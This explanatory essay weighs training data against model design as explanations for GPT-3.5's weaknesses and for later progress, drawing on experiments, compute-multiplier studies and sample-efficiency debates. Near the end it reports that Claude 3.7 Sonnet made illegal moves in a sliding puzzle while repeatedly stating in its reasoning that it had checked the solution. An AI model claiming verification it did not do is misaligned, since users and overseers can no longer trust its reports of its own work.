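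Allen-Zhu argues that Canon layers make long chains easier to learn. Models learn one-step questions first, then two-step questions, and so on. As the upper layers learn to take another step, the lower layers have to adjust to pass on information that the shorter questions didn't need. A Canon layer gives these corrections a direct route back to earlier positions in the text. In some experiments, networks with and without Canon layers learned one-step questions at the same speed and differed only on longer chains, as this explanation predicts.

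He describes the benefit as greater efficiency rather than greater capability, because an ordinary transformer could eventually reach similar accuracy with unlimited data and training. He also writes that failures in complex reasoning "typically stem from deficiencies in training data, not architectural limitations". The deficiency is usually a shortage of problems of intermediate difficulty. A model trained on one-step and three-step problems but no two-step problems may take a very long time to learn the three-step ones, and its success depends partly on chance.

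This supports the argument that training data limited GPT-3.5. But if web text contains few two-step problems, a network that learns faster will perform better after training on the same text.

The comparison with fixed-memory designs also shows that enough capacity doesn't guarantee good performance. In one task, the links amount to less than 1,700 bits, and Mamba2's memory holds about 1.2 million numbers. Mamba2 still rarely exceeded 99% accuracy on one or two steps, and these small errors accumulated over longer chains. Allen-Zhu attributes them to how the model compresses and retrieves information. He also tried Trockman and colleagues' starting weights for Mamba2, which gave no measurable benefit on his other tasks and often made results worse.

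It's less clear how much Canon layers help with real text. In academic-scale tests, a standard transformer did about as well with them as without. Allen-Zhu reports that they gave a strong advantage in preliminary results from models with up to 8 billion weights, trained on one to two trillion tokens. GPT-3.5 could also write out its steps, which removes most of the difficulty these experiments measure in following a chain of links.

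### Do different networks converge?

Some evidence favours James Betker's claim that models trained on the same dataset converge. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained a transformer, a Mamba model and RWKV, a modern recurrent network, six times each with different random seeds. All three had 130 to 169 million weights and were trained on the same roughly two billion tokens of web text in the same order.

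Throughout training, the researchers measured the probability that each model gave to each of tens of thousands of words in ordinary sentences. The models' predictions went through the same phases, first resembling word frequencies, then the frequencies of word pairs, then those of longer and longer phrases. From step 80 of 4,000 onwards, the probabilities from any two models had a correlation of at least 0.93, even when the architectures differed.

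The convergence is real, but it concerns average predictions, and most words are easy to predict from the few before them. Models whose predictions have a correlation of 0.93 can still differ a lot on the few words that depend on exact recall or several steps of reasoning. Mamba, for example, predicted text better than Pythia but was much worse at the phone book task.

Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, found a similar pattern among transformers alone. They trained 26 models with 7 to 8 billion weights on the same 140 billion tokens, followed by 10 billion tokens of longer texts. The models differed in four ways, each with a precedent in a well-known open model:

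- whether the network rescales its queries and keys before comparing them, and where in each layer it rescales its vectors
- whether several attention heads share the same keys and values
- whether some layers can see only nearby text
- whether the first stage of training uses passages of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens.

The fourth choice concerns training rather than architecture. All 26 models scored about the same on short texts, but their scores ranged from 29.9 to 56.4 on a set of tasks with 32,000 tokens of text. Most of the four choices did little harm alone but much more in combination. Restricting some layers to nearby text lowered scores by about one point in a model whose attention heads had their own keys and values, and by nine points on average in models whose heads shared them.

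More training didn't close the gap. The worst design scored lower after 50 billion tokens of long texts than a design like Llama 3's did after one billion. When the researchers extended the first stage of training to two trillion tokens for two of the designs, the better one stayed ahead. Allen-Zhu expects unlimited training to remove the differences in his experiments, but Bertsch and colleagues saw no sign of that at the scales they could test.

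Betker's claim therefore holds much better for average prediction than for abilities that average prediction barely measures, including arithmetic and long reasoning, where GPT-3.5 was weak.

### When a new design gets too much credit

A comparison can also mislead in the other direction. In 2025 Sapient Intelligence released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has only 27 million weights and did surprisingly well on François Chollet's ARC puzzles. In these puzzles, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. HRM has two connected modules, one that updates quickly and one that updates slowly. Its developers compared this arrangement to the brain and credited it for the model's ability.

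ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle competition, tested a change of architecture in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) scored 32% on a hidden set of the original puzzles. Replacing its two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, while keeping the rest of the method, changed the score by only a few points. Two other parts of the method mattered more. The model feeds its draft answer back in and revises it several times, and it trains on the example grids from the puzzles it will have to solve, along with rotated and recoloured copies.

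Training on those grids is clearly a matter of data, but the repeated revision is a design choice that gives a small network many more sequential steps. ARC Prize's analysis shows that HRM's two modules were unimportant, but it doesn't show that the design as a whole was unimportant.

The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau described in *Less is More* (2025), supports this reading. It replaces HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network of 7 million weights, applied repeatedly. It scored about 45% on the original ARC puzzles, higher than the score HRM's developers had reported.

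Architecture also clearly mattered in her experiments. She replaced attention with a layer that mixes positions using learned weights that are the same for every input, and trained both versions on the same puzzles. Without attention, accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles rose from about 75% to 87%, but accuracy on large mazes fell from 85% to zero. The better inductive bias therefore depended on the task. Fixed connections may suit Sudoku because its grid is small and always has the same layout.

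### The reversal curse

Researchers have proposed many kinds of remedies for one well-known failure of language models. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that a certain person composed a certain piece of music. The model could complete a fact in the order it had seen, but when given the piece and asked for the composer, it was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. GPT-4 showed the same weakness with real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time.

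A model easily answers the question when the original statement is in the prompt, so the architecture can represent the reversed fact. The failure comes from how training stores the fact in the weights. When a model learns to predict the next token of "A is B", the optimiser makes B more likely after A, but nothing in that sentence trains the model to produce A after B.

Stating a fact in both orders lets the model answer questions about it in either direction, but doesn't teach the model to reverse other facts. When Berglund and colleagues added paraphrases and other facts stated both ways, the reversed questions remained just as hard.

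Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) automated the remedy in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* by training models on each text twice, once as written and once backwards. Some versions kept names intact so that they stayed readable. Models trained this way did far better on reversed questions than ordinary models given the same amount of computation. The backward copies contain no new facts, so the original corpus already had the necessary information, but next-token prediction in one direction hadn't extracted it.

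A change of objective can have a similar effect without the backward copies. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe LLaDA, a model they built with 8 billion weights. The training program hides a random share of the tokens in each passage, from 0 to 100%, and the model predicts all the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. Sometimes B is visible and A is hidden, so the model gets practice in both directions.

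The researchers tested LLaDA and GPT-4o on famous Chinese poems by giving each model one line and asking for the next or the previous one. GPT-4o got about 83% of the next lines right but only 34% of the previous ones. LLaDA got roughly half of the next lines and a little over 40% of the previous ones. LLaDA's two scores were close partly because it was much worse than GPT-4o at the easier task of giving the next line. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because the models also differ in size and training data, and LLaDA's attention includes later text.

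In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) argue that a transformer represents the same person differently depending on whether the name comes first or last in a sentence, so what it learns with the name in one position doesn't transfer to the other. They designed a model that predicts its own internal representations of concepts rather than words, and report that it learned to reverse facts without training on reversed text or looking ahead in the text. Adding special memory layers improved the results further. However, they tested the model on small artificial tasks and changed the training objective along with the architecture.

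Of the three approaches, only backward training keeps the standard transformer and next-token prediction, so its success supports the data argument. But a person who reads that someone composed a piece of music can say who composed it without also reading the sentence backwards. Backward training adds examples to make up for the transformer's failure to make that inference from the original sentence.

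## How much of the measured progress came from data, and how much from model design?

Canon layers improve a transformer without changing its training text, and backward training improves one without changing its design. So data and design both matter, but these experiments can't show which has contributed more to progress since GPT-2, because they measure different abilities. Researchers compare the two by converting each improvement into the amount of training computation it saves.

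### The compute multiplier

Training computation, or compute, is measured in FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. Training takes about six FLOP per weight per token, so GPT-3 needed about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. An improvement's compute multiplier is the factor by which it reduces the compute a model needs to reach the same performance.

Suppose a model built to an old recipe scores 50% on a test after 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP of training. With a newer corpus, the same recipe reaches 50% after 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The newer corpus cuts the training compute by a factor of 4, so its multiplier is 4. A newer recipe with the old corpus takes 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a multiplier of 2. If the two gains are independent, using both takes 10¹⁸ FLOP, a multiplier of 8. Because the combined multiplier is a product, researchers usually divide the credit by logarithms. Here the corpus gets two thirds of the credit because it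 accounts for two of the three doublings.

Most estimates come from statistics on existing models. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), a study by MIT researchers and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, analyzed the scores of over 200 models on standard collections of text. It found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Its first author, Anson Ho of Epoch AI, collected the later estimates in February 2026. Their ranges run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess is about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

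The estimates are this uncertain partly because developers often don't disclose how much compute they used. The estimates also depend on the assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could seriously distort the results, and Ho accepts that the real rate might be as little as a ninth of his paper's estimate.

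These figures also can't separate data from design. Epoch AI's overview page, *AI software progress*, counts better algorithms, data and training techniques together, although people often call the total "algorithmic progress".

### Old and new recipes on old and new text

Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published a more direct comparison in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe and one public corpus. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The corpora range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked and upvoted on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered selection from the whole web.

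They trained combinations of these recipes and corpora from scratch:

1. They used five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on text held back from the same corpus.
2. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. They couldn't compare the models by loss, because the corpora differed and a model's loss depends on which text it has to predict.
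3. They plotted score against compute and read off how much compute each newer recipe or corpus needed to match the older one.

At the largest budget, changing the corpus gave a multiplier of 12.0 and changing the recipe gave 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the measured progress. Architecture probably accounts for less than the remaining third, because the recipes also differ in their optimisers, starting weights and learning-rate schedules.

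Patel and Han also tested every combination of seven recipes and seven corpora at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A formula that adds one number for the recipe and one for the corpus explained 88% of the variance in the scores. They concluded that improvements to recipes and corpora are mostly independent, so a developer doesn't need a particular recipe to benefit from a better corpus.

Their own figures suggest more overlap than that. If the 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold gains were independent, they would multiply to 44-fold. But when they compared the 2019 recipe and corpus directly with the 2025 pair, they found a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. Scores can roughly add up even when savings in compute don't multiply. The grid also had only one training run per cell, so some of the unexplained 12% is noise.

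The results also depend on the choice of test. Models trained on the Pile, a varied corpus that includes patents, legal opinions and program code, did much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText. This didn't surprise Patel and Han, because questions in ordinary English do little to test knowledge of patents or code. The Pile models might have done better on a programming test.

The biggest limitation is scale, since 10¹⁹ FLOP is about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. A small model can store less of what it learns, so poor text hurts it more than it hurts a large one. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 research note by the think tank Forethought, cites a paper that claims filtering becomes harmful with enough compute. Some evidence suggests that the choice of corpus still matters in larger models. In Nvidia's runs with 8 billion weights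 and a trillion tokens, changing the corpus moved an average score by up to 7 points, more than Allen-Zhu gained from Canon layers on the same tests.

The experiment also understates the value of work on model design. Patel and Han think the main value of that work was to make larger training runs possible. As networks grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and many design changes are meant to prevent this. Such a change may save no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the older methods work well enough.

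Most of the corpora were different selections from the same web archive, so the comparison covers a narrow range of training data. It leaves out text written by paid experts, examples generated by models, and practice on problems whose answers are checked, all of which developers now use heavily.

### Gains that grow with compute

A team at MIT seems to have reached the opposite conclusion. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by testing the improvements themselves. The figures here come from the revised version of the paper.

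Researchers first tested small changes that developers have made to transformers and their training, such as new activation functions, position encodings and optimisers. They changed one at a time in a small transformer and measured the compute it needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes reduced that compute by a factor of less than 2. Multiplying these gains together, along with the gain from switching from an LSTM to a transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold reduction, but testing the whole set directly gave only 7.9-fold.

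Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same web text to see whether the transformer's advantage changed with scale. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss as the part that no model could predict. The remaining loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs, where C is the training compute. Ten times as much compute therefore removes about 19% of a transformer's remaining loss but only 14% of an LSTM's. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget nearly doubles the transformer's multiplier, which was 7.9 for an easy target and 29 for a harder one. If the curves continue unchanged to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a leading model's budget in 2023, the multiplier would reach 352.

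The other gain that grows with compute came from dividing the compute budget differently between model size and the amount of text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending most of any extra compute on a bigger model. Under their recommendation, a developer with 100 times the compute would make the model about 29 times as large but use only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, a DeepMind team showed with its Chinchilla model that both should grow about tenfold for the same increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate a multiplier of 3.7 for this correction at 2023 budgets.

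Under the old rule, GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per weight, while DeepMind's researchers recommended about 20. According to the loss formula that Gundlach and colleagues use, a smaller model trained on more text could have matched GPT-3's loss with about a third of the compute. They count correcting this ratio as an algorithmic improvement, but someone who thinks data set the limits could fairly say that GPT-3 had too little text for its size.

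All the other improvements together contribute a factor of 2.6, bringing the reconstructed total to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two gains that grow with compute make up 88% of that total, and the move from LSTMs to transformers alone makes up 72%.

These totals depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer had 29 million weights, and the 2023 budget is roughly a hundred thousand times what the largest LSTM used. Ho, writing about the earlier version of the paper, calls this kind of extrapolation heroic. If the gap between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total would range from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The earlier version gave a total of 6,930, about twice the current one. Researchers have also put far less effort into tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, so a well-tuned LSTM might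 scale better than these did.

The paper may also underrate mixture-of-experts layers, one of the smaller changes. Gundlach and colleagues took a constant multiplier of 2 for these layers from earlier studies, but Forethought points to two other studies that found multipliers of 7 and 20, both of which grew with compute.

### Why the two results can both be right

Each study leaves out most of what the other one found.

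| | Patel and Han | Gundlach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2019 to 2025 | 2012 to 2023 |
| Designs compared | Transformers only | LSTMs and transformers |
| Training text | One corpus for each year | The same corpus throughout |
| Measure of performance | Score on ten tests | Loss on text from that corpus |
| Largest gain | Better text, 12-fold at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Transformers, 352-fold by extrapolation to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |

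Patel and Han's oldest recipe is already a transformer, so their figure of 3.7 excludes the gain from adopting transformers. It also excludes the Chinchilla correction, because they chose a good model size for every combination. These two improvements make up most of the total in Gundlach and colleagues' study, which used one corpus throughout and so couldn't have detected a gain from better text.

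Both studies did test the many small changes to transformers, and their results are fairly similar. Patel and Han found a multiplier of 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues' earlier paper found a multiplier of only about 1.3 for a modern transformer over a version with parts from 2017, according to Forethought's summary. Both multipliers are small for so many years of work.

The studies disagree more about the size of the data gain. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison of corpora at budgets of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another. The newest corpus there had a claimed gain of tenfold, close to Patel and Han's figure of 12. Most of the improvement may therefore be recent and come from better filtering.

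GPT-3.5 was already a transformer, so the largest gain in the MIT reconstruction, the switch from LSTMs to transformers, can't explain how its successors overtook it. That gain does count against Jack Morris's suspicion that another design would have learned from the web just as well. If the fitted curves hold, an LSTM would have needed hundreds of times GPT-3's compute to match it, more than anyone had in 2020.

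### What Millidge, Byrnes and Ho make of the evidence

In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2, although their architectures are almost the same. Qwen3's developers trained it on more text, much of which resembled the tasks used to test models. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, which no benchmark covers. He also notes that two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each earn about a billion dollars a year, mostly from AI developers.

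As usual in such comparisons, Qwen3's improvement can't all be attributed to the quality of its text, because training a model of a given size on a larger corpus also takes more compute. Millidge proposed a better test, training old and new designs on old and new corpora with equal compute, and said he expected the corpora to matter more. Patel and Han's small-scale results mostly support his prediction.

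The person who reposted Millidge's essay on a discussion forum cited a paper by Gundlach and colleagues in support of it, then withdrew that claim after readers objected. One of the paper's co-authors argued in the discussion that the results don't show that better data made all the difference, and that many specific improvements have produced specific abilities that are hard to measure in the same units.

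AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives design even less credit for recent progress. He thinks the transformer was a major advance, but that all changes to the core learning method since 2018 add up to less than a tenfold improvement. He considers Epoch's threefold yearly gain largely an artefact, because the transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with scale. If developers adopted transformers once and then only built larger ones, the growing lead could appear in a statistical estimate as a steady stream of new ideas.

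As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open model by Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests but cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold saving. Byrnes suggests that the saving could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from more efficient software and 8 from better data. The last three are guesses, but Patel and Han later measured similar factors for learning methods and data.

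One reader objected to Byrnes's essay on the grounds that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested many newer methods, including changes to attention, mixture-of-experts layers and optimisers. Gundlach replied that his paper covered only the period up to 2023. The same reader observed that DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher needed about a tenth of the compute of two later open model families to reach the same score on the HellaSwag test, with no obvious algorithmic reason. Byrnes answered that Gopher had trained on about twenty times as much text from books, so the difference may come more from data than from design. Another reader thought small experiments could easily miss gains that appear only in large models, and Byrnes agreed that the paper's accounting probably has minor errors.

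The split between data and algorithms also depends on how each is defined. One commenter counts generated training data as algorithmic progress, because a better algorithm produced it. Practice problems for reinforcement learning are useless without reinforcement learning, so no calculation can determine which of the two caused the gain. The same problem arises when a reasoning model's own solutions count as data.

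Ho takes a position between the other two. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so if efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Their designs don't seem different enough to explain a gain that large. Ho thinks better data explains much of the gain, and a few changes whose value grows with compute explain much of the rest. He finds data the better explanation for the improvements of the past year, when training compute hardly grew.

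Ho's best evidence for data is distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance for 3% of the training compute. But that figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, so it overstates the saving. Epoch's own *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that distillation and generated data may distort its estimates in this way. Ho also admits that distillation doesn't fully explain the findings, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

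All three accounts concern the progress that remains after accounting for compute, which may have been the largest factor. *Is There "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that training compute for the best models rose almost 5,000-fold over the period it studied, far more than its multipliers for shared technical progress or for individual companies' methods. Those methods mattered much more for small, efficient models. Extra compute is usually used to train larger networks on more text, so this gain also can't be credited entirely to data or to model design.

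### What efficiency can't show about ability

A compute multiplier can be calculated only if the older method eventually reaches the same score. Bai and colleagues' small transformer didn't learn four-digit multiplication from bare questions and answers even with much longer training, so their experiment gives no multiplier for the improvement from writing out the intermediate steps. If GPT-3.5's weaknesses were of this kind, efficiency studies would miss the changes that fixed them.

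Even within one family of methods, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. If each model in a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models is twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, the series makes no progress when measured against ordinary transformers, because the multiplier stays at 2. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, measured against LSTMs, the same models become 63% more efficient every year, without any new invention.

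A better method for long multiplication or planning would barely change either loss or OLMES scores. These measurements also leave out much else that separates GPT-3.5 from later models. Byrnes lists longer context windows separately because he doesn't know how to express their value as a multiplier, and he treats reinforcement learning and training on human ratings as changes that aren't really about efficiency. Epoch once estimated that the gains from early reasoning models on two tests of science and mathematics were equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute. That estimate is useful for planning a budget, but it doesn't establish that GPT-3.5 would have learned to reason through competition problems if OpenAI had simply trained it for ten times as long.

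The estimates are more informative about which models are practical to build than about what a design could learn. A design that needs a thousand times more compute may be able to represent and eventually learn the same abilities, but no one will build it. The estimates also compare models only with other models, not with people, who learn from far less text.

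## Is the need for so much data itself a limit of the architecture?

Missing data may explain why GPT-3.5 lacked some abilities, but people acquire many of the same abilities from far less experience. If the comparison is fair, the underlying problem is how much data GPT-3.5 needed to learn them. A learner that needs less data to reach a given competence has higher sample efficiency.

### Two hundred million words

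In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to roughly 200 million words by age 18. He estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and he calls the difference close to a million-fold. By his figures, the difference is 50,000-fold for ten trillion tokens and 500,000-fold for a hundred trillion, so a million is at the top of the range.

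GPT-3's 300 billion tokens were only about 1,500 times a person's total, so the gap has widened as models have improved. This fits Patel's view that developers have mostly added more and better data, without clearly making models learn more from each example. In his later experiment with Han, better corpora contributed more than better recipes, which also supports this view.

But these totals are for learners with different abilities. A leading model knows more languages, facts and programming libraries than any adult, and much of its training text goes towards that breadth. Patel therefore also compares how much teaching it takes to add one more skill. He says developers still hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes for a model that has already read most of the web, while an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language.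 During reinforcement learning, the model may then attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times, where a student would do it once or twice.

This second comparison matters more, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *LIMO*, 817 worked solutions were enough for a model to get good results on the AIME, and a keen student probably works through as many. A model can learn a new skill from few examples when its training corpus already covers the background material, but Patel's examples come from fields where it doesn't.

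### Evolution and the senses

A common reply is that evolution trained people long before they were born. Patel answers that the human genome is too small to hold a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, but it has about three billion letters from an alphabet of four, so it can store only about 0.75 gigabytes. GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Patel thinks that evolution instead found something like good training settings and a good training objective, and that the brain forms its detailed connections during life.

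This reply supports the objection about GPT-3.5, because if evolution gave people a better objective and a better-arranged network, their advantage lies in the design of the learner. A useful design can also be very compact, as Wei's 321-weight network for long multiplication shows.

A second reply is that people also see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that sensory input would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would shrink the gap to between 100-fold and 10,000-fold. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post, estimates that the sensory stream is at least as large as a leading model's training corpus. It argues that a child learns most of what a word means from the world and then attaches the label, while a model trained only on text has to learn the meaning from other words.

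Patel replies that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. Steven Byrnes makes a similar point in the comments on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. He believes that over 99% of sensory data is visual, yet people blind from birth are about as capable as sighted people. This is a good answer to anyone who only counts bytes of sensory data, but it doesn't show that experience beyond language is unimportant. Nobody has ever grown up on text alone, since even deafblind people handle objects, move around and deal with other people.

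*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment that tested how much people rely on prior knowledge when they play a computer game. Researchers changed a simple platform game so that its objects no longer looked familiar, for example by drawing keys and monsters as plain blocks and disguising the ladders. When they hid the main visual cues together, the time people took to finish rose from under two minutes to over twenty. A learning program tested on a smaller version of the game was hardly affected by losing most of the same cues, because it had never used them. So a large part of people's speed comes from prior knowledge, though the experiment can't show whether that knowledge came from evolution or from childhood.

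Byrnes argues that prior experience doesn't fully explain how quickly people learn. A teenager with a childhood of other experience learns to drive in a few dozen hours, but he says no one can give a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. If that worked, he argues, companies would have done it, because it would be far easier than their current methods. The post's author replies that a much larger version of an existing algorithm, trained on about two years of varied driving, has perhaps a 60% chance of learning to drive as well as a person. Nobody has tried this. The author also agrees that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, so the two disagree mainly about how far current methods have to go.

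### Would a larger network need less text?

Larger networks learn more from the same text, and the brain is very large. It has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, while Patel guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion weights. He replies that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data. He gives only the result, but it follows from the formula that DeepMind's researchers fitted in their work on Chinchilla:

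L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results of many training runs. The second term is the extra loss from having too small a network, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text. The derivation takes four steps:

1. Training compute is proportional to N × D. With a fixed budget, making N 1% larger means making D 1% smaller. The size term then falls by α% and the data term rises by β%. At the best split the two changes cancel, so αA/N^α = βB/D^β.
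2. The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together are (1 + β/α) times the data term.
3. In an infinitely large network the size term is zero. To have the same loss as before, the network can afford a data term (1 + β/α) times as large.
4. Since the data term is proportional to 1/D^β, the network can reach that loss with (1 + β/α)^(1/β) times less text.

With DeepMind's published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, unlimited model size would cut the data needed by a factor of 8.5. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found that these values didn't fit the underlying results well and re-estimated them at about 0.35 and 0.37, which lowers the factor to 7.1. A brain-sized network, with 20 times the 5 trillion weights that Patel assumes, would cut the data needed a little over fourfold on either set of values. Even at unlimited size, a model that now needs ten trillion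 tokens would need more than a trillion.

The calculation assumes that developers split their compute optimally between model size and training text, but many don't. They often train a small model on far more text than the formula recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Kim, Kotha and colleagues, in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, mention ratios of 2,000 tokens per weight, a hundred times DeepMind's recommendation. For a model with 8 billion weights at that ratio, the corrected formula gives about a 175-fold reduction in the text needed, because most of the avoidable loss came from the network's small size. So part of the need for text comes from an economic choice. Even after this reduction, training would still need about 90 billion tokens, more than 400 times a person's total.

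The formula also describes only transformers trained in the usual way, mostly on text they haven't seen before, so it doesn't predict the curve for another architecture, objective or optimiser. Patel concludes that people are on a different curve, which is plausible, but the formula can't show which difference between people and models is responsible.

Some of Patel's readers objected to using loss as the measure. One argued that people would predict the next token much worse than language models do, so matching a model's loss isn't what people learn to do. This conflicts with the low loss figure Branwen gave for people in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Another reader pointed out that a small drop in loss can bring a large change in ability, perhaps including the ability to learn from few examples. That is possible, but it gives no reason to expect such a jump at any particular size.

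### Training on as much text as a person hears

Kim and colleagues limited a transformer to 200 million tokens of web text, the amount Patel estimates for a person, and asked how well it could perform with unlimited computation.

The usual way to train on limited text is to go through it several times with a larger network. Both steps helped at first, but then the models began to memorise the text and got worse at predicting new text. A network with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, whereas in the Chinchilla formula a larger network always does better.

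Kim and colleagues then increased weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step and so discourages memorisation. The best setting for their largest networks was about 30 times the standard one. With this stronger weight decay, larger networks again did better than smaller ones. The researchers also trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Equivalent increase in data |
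|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, one network with 1.4 billion weights | 2.09-fold |
| Strong weight decay, projected to unlimited size | 2.29-fold |
| Average of five networks with 1.4 billion weights each | 3.75-fold |
| Both methods, projected to unlimited size and number | 5.17-fold |

The final model could be small. A single network with 300 million weights, trained partly on text generated by a group of eight networks, kept 83% of the group's improvement.

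The architecture and the corpus stayed the same, so the training method alone cut the need for data by a factor of about four, or five if the projection is right. Some of the transformer's need for text therefore comes from training methods that developers adopted when text was plentiful. But the projected loss fell only from 3.75 to 3.17, and the researchers' curves suggest it would be about 1.9 with unlimited text. The researchers also project roughly the same multiplier for larger corpora, and a constant factor of five closes little of a gap that is 1,500-fold or more.

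In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern Branwen proposes a more radical change in training method. He would train extremely large networks at very high learning rates on small, varied and heavily filtered datasets. He predicts that such a network would perform badly until near the end of training and memorise little, but would then generalise much as people do. If he is right, the need for so much data may not be a limit of the transformer itself. The results from Kim and colleagues are mildly encouraging, since large networks made better use of scarce text when they were prevented from memorising it. But those experiments were far from the training regime Branwen describes, which is still untested.

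### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning may be a fairer comparison to human learning than training is. On this view, training corresponds to evolution and childhood together, and reading the prompt corresponds to an adult learning something new. A commenter in *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), an online discussion of Patel's essay, says that models can learn from a few examples in the prompt, or even one, and that this works well enough for new programming languages. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) also says that in-context learning is much more sample-efficient than training from scratch.

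This is good evidence that transformers can sometimes learn quickly, but they first have to acquire the ability. Chan and colleagues found that a transformer learns to use its prompt in this way only after training on suitable data, and leading models have trained on trillions of tokens of it.

In-context learning can also fail on very simple tasks. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, a 2025 post by Kaj Sotala, quotes a user who repeatedly beat OpenAI's o1 at tic-tac-toe with the same strategy in one conversation. The prompt contained every lost game, and the user encouraged the model to try something else. o1 varied its moves seemingly at random, and sometimes tried mirror images of moves that had already failed.

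### A separate fix for every failure

Sotala accepts that a transformer could do all the tasks in his post and that a little training would fix each failure. He is concerned that models needed that training, because their existing training covered so much related material that they should have been able to work the tasks out. He doubts that a learner that can't do this will cope with real novelty.

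His main example is a sliding puzzle. A piece can move into an empty square beside, above or below it, and the model must get from the start to the target in as few moves as possible.

| Row | Start | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Sun, Leaf, empty | Snake, Star, Flower |
| Middle | Bell, Snake, Star | empty, Sun, empty |
| Bottom | empty, Flower, empty | Leaf, empty, Bell |

The distances the six pieces have to travel add up to 15, so no solution can take fewer than 15 moves, and one with exactly 15 exists. In early 2025, all five models that Sotala tried made illegal moves. In Claude 3.7 Sonnet's diagrams, pieces vanished and reappeared, although it wrote several times in its reasoning that it had checked the solution. When he asked Claude how to solve such puzzles in general before giving it this one, it wrote a search program and found a 15-move solution. Claude had the knowledge it needed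 but hadn't applied it at first, much as GPT-4o could play good chess only with the right prompt.

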